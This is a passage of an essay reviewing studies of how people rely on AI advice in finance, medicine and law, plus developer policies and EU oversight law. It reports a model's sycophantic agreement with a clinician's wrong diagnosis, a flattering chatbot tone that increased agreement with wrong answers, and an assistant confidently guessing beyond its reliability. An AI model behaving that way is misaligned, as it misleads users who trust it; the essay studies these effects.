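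By Raz's test, then, the tool had authority for some clients and little or none for others, although it used the same method for everyone. But clients chose whether to adopt it, and those who did traded more and had more money invested than those who didn't, so it may be less useful to a cautious saver who rarely looks at her account.

### One pension, two chatbots

A general-purpose assistant can produce a similar-looking portfolio from a table of products. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how savers respond to such a portfolio. In spring 2024 they recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who already bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension between eleven products, saw a portfolio from an AI system and could then revise their own. A simulation of the final portfolio determined a bonus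 of up to 30,000 won, so both return and risk affected the bonus.

Half the savers saw a portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw one from GPT-4o, but none of them learned which model had produced theirs. Both models used the same table of products.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In low-risk products | 20% | 40% |
| In high-risk or very high-risk products | 60% | 20% |
| Number of products held | 7 | 10 |
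| Expected return a year, before inflation and fees | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Standard deviation | 9.6% | 3.3% |

Each model also gave varying answers to the same question. Choi and colleagues asked it 100 times and used the model's most frequent answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. The level of risk these savers got depended on which model the researchers had assigned them, whereas a robo-adviser at least bases it on the client's answers.

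Savers assigned to different recommendations ended up with portfolios that differed, on average, by about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Of all participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the portfolio they had been shown, covering about half the distance on average. A short explanation of the reasoning behind the recommended portfolio had no detectable effect.

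Moving halfway towards a recommendation makes sense when two people are estimating the same quantity, because the average of their guesses is often better than either guess. But the savers weren't estimating a quantity, and the recommendation contained no information about how much risk any of them could bear. Suppose a woman decides after some thought to put 20% of her pension in high-risk products. If she moves halfway towards GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio, she ends up with 40%. If she moves halfway towards GPT-4o's, she stays at 20%. She has kept some of her own judgement in both cases, but the risk to her retirement still depends on which model she happens to see.

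None of this counts as over-reliance on the usual measure, because neither portfolio was wrong advice. It is even unclear which portfolio offered more return for its risk. GPT-4o's did if the products' returns are unrelated, but the other did if they tend to rise and fall together slightly, as investments usually do. The two groups of savers, who each saw a different portfolio, took different amounts of risk, but neither earned a detectably better return for the risk it took.

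The savers weren't good judges of the advice. Afterwards, 27% believed that their own first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but the researchers calculated that this was true for 3%. Those who believed this changed their portfolios as much as the others did, but moved less towards the AI's recommendation.

The pension was imaginary and the bonus was small, so people might resist the advice more with their own savings. They might also resist it less, because a real chatbot would answer their doubts.

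### Advice with a banker's name on it

People also respond to who seems to stand behind financial advice, as customers of a German savings bank showed in 2021. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues trained a neural network on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside its training data. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed a set of loans, saw the program's risk ratings and gave final recommendations. They changed some of the program's advice, but this did not make it significantly better or worse.

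The researchers then approached customers in two branches and gave them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. The customers made each decision once alone and once with advice. One group got advice from the AI, another from a banker who had worked with the AI, and a third got the banker's advice with no mention of AI. At least a tenth of the customers would receive the real proceeds of one decision.

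On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The increase was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point increase could be due to chance. Customers who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so knowing about the AI doesn't seem to have made customers more likely to follow the banker's advice.

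In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues told all participants that the advice was right about 70% of the time, whoever gave it. They concluded that people followed the advice more when it came from the banker because they felt more comfortable trusting a person, not because they thought it was more accurate.

The customers profited from this feeling. Yang and colleagues estimate that those with a banker in the loop earned 45% more after advice than those with the AI alone. That figure probably makes the benefit sound larger than it was, because it comes from a logarithmic scale on which total losses weigh very heavily. Avoiding a total loss in 8 more cases out of 100 would produce roughly the same figure but would add only about €8 to the average return on a €100 stake. The customers gained because the advice happened to be good, with seven of the ten recommendations correct.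 If the program had been unreliable, the banker's name would have led more of them into bad loans, as the researchers warn.

An older study, *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), seems to conflict with this. It found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often left them and third parties worse off. Participants' payments depended on their choices, but the task was deliberately not about finance or any other specific domain.

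The two findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues compared an AI alone with an AI and a banker together, and people can follow the AI alone too readily but follow the pair even more readily. In both experiments, something other than the adviser's accuracy changed how far people followed it. A chatbot's personality may have the same effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted a financial chatbot more when it had an extroverted personality, although its guidance was worse.

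### A hundred years of feedback

Investors can't rely on returns to correct these mistakes, because luck affects returns far more than most advisers do. An investor who follows an adviser for a few years, compares the results with a benchmark such as a cheap index fund, and leaves if they are poor may be reacting mostly to luck.

Suppose an adviser really does add 1 percentage point a year, and that the yearly gap between his results and the benchmark varies around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points. After n years, the standard error of his average, which measures how far luck could have pushed it, is 5 ÷ √n. Statisticians usually want an effect of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously:

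1 = 2 × 5 ÷ √n, so √n = 10 and n = 100 years

The client would need 100 years of results to tell his edge from luck. Checking the account every month doesn't shorten the wait. She would have twelve times as many results, but each month's edge would be a twelfth of a point and luck would be larger relative to that edge, so she would still need 1,200 months.

If the yearly gaps are independent and follow a bell curve, this is how often a good adviser would look like a bad one:

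| Years of results | Chance that the adviser is behind the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 14% |
| 100 | 2% |

An adviser who *costs* his clients 1 point a year has the same chances of being ahead. An investor might start out thinking her adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. If he is ahead by exactly 1 point a year after ten years, as a good adviser should be, the odds that he is good have risen only to about 2.2 to 1. By contrast, ten questions with the answers shown would be plenty to tell whether Biswas and colleagues' assistant was working on its best task or its worst.

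A larger or steadier advantage shows up sooner. An adviser who added 3 points would need about 11 years to show it, and one who added 1 point with a standard deviation of only 2 would need 16. A chatbot is unlikely to run on the same model for that long.

Someone who partly follows a chatbot's advice ends up with a portfolio that mixes its choices with her own, as most of the Korean savers did. She also cannot tell from the portfolio's returns, however long she holds it, whether she or the chatbot was right.

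Without feedback, people may change how much they rely on an adviser for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people eight financial decisions, on topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement, and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them.

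Among participants who received advice every time, those who rated their own financial skills highly switched to the AI's choice 38% of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73% for the others. Some who refused had already picked the other good option, so refusing wasn't always a mistake. Participants who rated their skills highly also became less willing to accept advice as the session went on, although the advice stayed sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment.

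### What an investor can check instead

The schoolteacher can't tell from her returns whether her manager is skilful, but she can soon tell whether he is following her instructions. If his mandate forbids buying shares in single companies and her statement lists one, she can see without any statistics that he has broken it. She can also see his fees, and a yearly fee of 1% cancels a 1-point advantage in annual returns regardless of luck.

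An investor can also measure a manager's risk much faster than the manager's skill. If she agreed to a portfolio with a standard deviation of 10% a year and the manager runs one at 20%, twelve monthly results will usually be enough to raise suspicion. The condition that a person should be able to notice a failing adviser and stop relying on it can therefore hold for an investor with a mandate when the manager breaks its terms, but not when the manager keeps to them and picks investments badly.

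An adviser should be better than the person it advises, and this condition held for the Indian investors who owned only a few stocks. There is no sign that it held for the Korean savers, since the advice changed how much risk they took without improving their return for that risk.

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell when a question falls outside the domain. The savers could only divide money between eleven products, and the bank's customers could only accept or refuse a loan. An investment mandate sets the boundary by listing what the manager may buy, but a chatbot user can move from asking about her pension to asking whether to retire early, and then whether to lend her brother the deposit for a house. A policy of deferring on "finance" would cover all three questions, even though a chatbot's skill at picking funds is no evidence that it can advise her well on the loan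 to her brother.

She could write her own mandate, with a purpose, a limit on risky assets and the questions she will decide herself. She would do best to write it before she asks for a portfolio, because about three-quarters of the Korean savers moved towards whichever portfolio they saw.

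## What keeps reliance on an AI adviser within limits?

Chatbot users usually have no equivalent of the written limits an investor can set for a manager in advance, so any limits on their reliance have to come from their own habits, the assistant's design, or laws that require someone to check its output. Experimenters have tried many such measures, and several change how much people rely on AI, but measures that help people tell good advice from bad are harder to find. A measure that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

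### Answering before the AI does

A user can answer a question herself before she sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion. The other two made people wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants swapped ingredients to make meals healthier. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. They gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

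Answering first probably protects people less than this result suggests. In nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the advice, so much of the over-reliance in this literature occurred even though people had answered first. The Korean savers, for example, each built a portfolio before seeing the AI's, and most still changed their own.

Medical teachers have started asking students to answer before they consult an AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Their accuracy rose, which shows that the chatbot helped. But every student answered first, so the exercise doesn't show whether answering first also helped.

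It may also matter whether the user tells the AI what she thinks. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's wrong first diagnosis can steer a model towards the same mistake, and that the model's confident answer may then seem to confirm it. It suggests, as an idea to test, recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either influences the other. A patient who asks "I think this is eczema, am I right?" should therefore trust a yes less than she would trust the same diagnosis after only describing the rash.

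### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

Designers can also tell people how reliable the advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors could consult or ignore the recommendations, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

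The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers planned to set the colours. Three language models would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the signal:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three ratings are 95%, 90% and 60%. The average is about 82%, so the doctor sees the color red. If the lowest rating were 75% instead, the average would be about 87% and she would see orange.

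Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice. If the signals made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But they could also have raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right, by leading doctors to reject good advice. The average therefore doesn't show whether doctors got better at telling wrong advice from right or only became more cautious about all of it.

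The signals might also work less well on an AI's natural errors. A model may easily spot a planted mistake in a case it could have solved, but it is more likely to share another model's real mistakes. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, also the model behind the recommendations. Since the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show which helped.

A doctor who follows the colours is partly deferring to them, which is reasonable if they are accurate. They give her evidence about this type of question and this particular answer, which users of a general-purpose assistant usually lack. An assistant that answers every type of question would need a separate accuracy figure for each type and a way to decide which figure applies.

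### Holding back some answers

An assistant could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues studied how this affects people's willingness to accept the advice they do get. Of the 455 people in their financial experiment, 213 got advice on all eight decisions. The other 242 twice saw only the message "No advice available". The researchers had told them that the assistant advised when its input would be useful, but had chosen the gaps at random.

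| How participants rated their financial skills | Accepted advice in the last two decisions, no gaps | Accepted it after two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Highly | 38% | 53% |
| Less highly | 73% | 68% |

The 5-point fall in the second row could be chance. Among people who rated themselves highly, the gaps seem to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted the advice when their first answer was wrong. They accepted it 61% of the time before the first gap and 67% afterwards, while acceptance in the group with no gaps fell from 57% to 41% over the same period.

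Wolczynski and colleagues think the gaps gave confident people a rest from weighing advice, and these participants did report less mental effort. But the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the 15-point difference.

All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If the advice had been bad, the same gaps might have increased over-reliance. It is a little worrying that random gaps worked, because people couldn't tell that they were random. A company could make its assistant seem selective without making it more accurate.

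### Explanations and visible reasoning

It seems natural to ask an adviser for reasons. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

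| Format of the advice | AI's first suggestion was right | Gain over radiologists working alone | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

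Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. The last column offers little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after the researchers adjusted for this, but it made no significant difference on the cases where the AI was equally accurate in every format. Those may also be the cases where help mattered least.

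The ranked list did worst. The radiologists followed the AI's wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list, even though doctors normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Perhaps a list makes it seem that someone has already considered the alternatives. However, the 80% figure comes from only a few cases, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

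In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) think developers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons. They argue that step-by-step text resembles a person thinking, which makes a program look like something one could defer to. Whether a user does defer also depends on whether she believes the program knows more than she does. If she has both impressions, she may then assume that a system good at one task is good at many. The displayed steps may not be how the model reached its answer, and chatbots often show only a summary or a label such as "evaluating".

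This argument is not based on an experiment, and the radiologists did best when they could see the reasoning. But a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. A patient who reads an equally orderly argument about medical negligence may have nothing to compare it with, and Liu and colleagues note that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice. Showing the reasoning could therefore help specialists but mislead laypeople.

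Laypeople may do better with the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could accept a verdict or ask for more research, and they could open the two documents it was based on. They rated the documents the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether it was confident. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

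In an early test, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Reading that closely guards against over-reliance, but it saves little time. Having the documents on the same screen probably made people more likely to read them. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

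### A friendlier chatbot

Tone can affect reliance even when the content stays the same. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Half the participants got the answers in a neutral tone. The rest got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer of more help. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots.

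The warm version of the chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. That would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. So warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than specifically worse at spotting its errors. It had no detectable effect on how many questions they got right, partly because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

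Access to a search engine didn't prevent over-reliance. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether people checked depended on their general trust in chatbots, not on whether this chatbot was right. Visiting websites didn't make people detectably more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results. Telling users to check the answers may therefore do little for people who never check, and waste the time of those who already check every answer.

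### What developers tell their assistants about dependence

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which occurs on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Two of the largest AI companies have published documents on how their models should behave that aim to discourage unhealthy dependence without forbidding reliance.

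Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. If she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. The constitution compares healthy trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, whose claims people often can't check. It adds that the source must be reliable and that people's trust must respond to whether it is. Wolff's patient meets that standard as long as he stays ready to change doctors.

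The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on rules for particular situations. On legal, medical and financial matters, they tell the assistant to help users understand their circumstances, state its limitations and suggest a professional where appropriate. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The Model Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

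That ranking implies that an assistant should give a hedged answer only if the answer is likely enough to be right, but it doesn't settle how likely. Suppose a hedged right answer scores one point, no answer scores zero, and a hedged wrong answer loses two points. The assistant should then answer if its chance of being right is above two-thirds. An assistant that is right 90% of the time about medicines should answer, and one that is right 60% of the time about tenancy law should not. If a wrong answer loses only one point, both should answer. As with the biopsy, somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is.

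Both companies also want their models to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and warn against lecturing them. These are goals, and a model can meet them only to the extent that it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues think current language models can't reliably express their uncertainty.

### One conversation about an injury, a lawsuit and a settlement

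Suppose a woman in England asks a chatbot whether gentamicin, an antibiotic she received in hospital, could have caused her hearing loss. The chatbot correctly tells her that the drug can damage hearing and that doctors usually monitor its level in the blood. She then asks whether she should sue the hospital, and how to invest the £60,000 she hopes to receive.

The assistant could use the same tone to tell her that she has a strong case and should put 60% of the money in shares. This answer is the easiest to use and the most likely to mislead her. Whether she has a case depends on the hospital's records, and how much she should put in risky investments depends on when she needs the money. She can't tell from the reply that the assistant is now guessing about both. Even if little of her trust carries over from the medical answer, she may have trusted the assistant about law and money from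 the start.

The assistant could instead tell her that it is less reliable here, and why. For example, it might say that the effects of gentamicin are well documented, but that it can't judge negligence without knowing whether anyone measured the level of the drug in her blood. Such a warning works like the coloured signals in the trial with the doctors, as long as it varies with the question. If the answer about gentamicin carried the same disclaimer, she couldn't tell from it that the answer about the lawsuit was less reliable.

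Asking what she wants is just as important, because the assistant cannot work out from legal knowledge whether she would find two years of litigation worthwhile. She may mainly want an apology, or an assurance that the hospital has changed its procedures, in which case a formal complaint might serve her better. Before suggesting a portfolio for the settlement, the assistant should ask when she will need the money and how much of it she could afford to lose.

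A referral puts her in something like the position of Wolff's patient, who has a different adviser for each type of question. A solicitor can obtain the medical records and will be accountable for the advice. But just telling her to consult a lawyer is not much help. The referral is much more useful if the assistant also tells her which documents to take to a first meeting and mentions that, in England, a person usually has three years to start a clinical negligence claim, counted from the injury or from when they learned of it.

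The assistant could also decline to discuss anything but medicine. That would limit its influence to the subject where it had done well, but she might never hear about the deadline. The best reply probably combines several of these approaches by stating the deadline, explaining what the case depends on, asking what she hopes to achieve, and recommending a solicitor to judge whether she would win.

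### Paternalism and the price of a refusal

One could object that these measures are paternalistic, and for some of them the objection is fair. The woman is an adult who asked a question, and answering her with questions and warnings seems to imply that she can't handle a straight answer. Requiring her to commit to her own answer before seeing the assistant's would impose effort on her for her own good, although she could reasonably choose to work that way herself.

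The complaint is a much weaker objection to telling her that the assistant is less reliable on law, because she can still do whatever it suggests. She also gains the grounds that Raz thought people needed for choosing whom to follow. Asking about her goals doesn't override her judgement either, because the assistant needs her answer to give advice that suits her.

Refusing is different, since it withholds information she asked for. Whether it helps depends on what she does next. Suppose an assistant is right on 60% of legal questions, a lawyer is right on 95%, and a person with no help is right on 50%. If a share q of the people it refuses go to a lawyer and the rest guess, they will be right on average:

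95q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 45q per cent of the time

That beats the assistant's 60% only if q is above 10 ÷ 45, or about 22%. If the assistant improves to 80%, the required share rises to 67%. Refusals therefore become harder to justify as AI systems improve, and they harm people who can't afford a lawyer most.

This calculation overstates the benefit of refusing because it assumes that nobody who gets an answer from the assistant also sees a lawyer. If the assistant can both answer and recommend a lawyer, refusing helps only to the extent that an answer discourages people from seeing one. None of these experiments measured that effect. It could be large for someone the chatbot has assured she has no case, and small for someone who has just learned she has a deadline.

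### What the law requires of human checkers

The law has mostly tried to limit reliance on AI by keeping a person in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

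These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

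Knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors lowered scores even among doctors trained in AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment on difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident with AI help even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. A person's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the AI's advice.

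With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection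 because one company calculated the score and another sent the refusal.

The ruling rightly focuses on what determines the outcome rather than who signs the letter. But you can't tell whether an employee has checked a score from how often she agrees with it, because someone who carefully checks an excellent score will agree with it almost every time. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications and the score recommends the wrong decision on 50 of them.

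| What the employee does | Agrees with the score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything it recommends | 100% | 50 |
| Overrules it 50 times at random | 95% | 95 |
| Overrules it on the 50 errors | 95% | 0 |

A lender could make its checks look genuine by telling staff to overrule the score now and then, but this would nearly double the number of mistakes. To test whether the checks work, someone has to compare the overruled decisions with the ones that stood, or plant known errors and count how many the staff catch.

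A nominal check is therefore not enough, and even a sincere one may not be. The employee needs time, the authority to disagree, and preferably some information that the score leaves out. Where Article 22 allows automated decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, it gives that person the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the result. She may be able to supply the missing information. If she can show that a debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name, the reviewer has a reason to overrule the score, even if it generally predicts defaults better than the reviewer does.

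None of this does much to protect the woman with the hearing loss. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose assistant that answers her questions about suing and investing would not normally qualify. She also makes the choices herself, so there is no decision by a lender or court for her to contest, and she is the only person checking the chatbot's advice.
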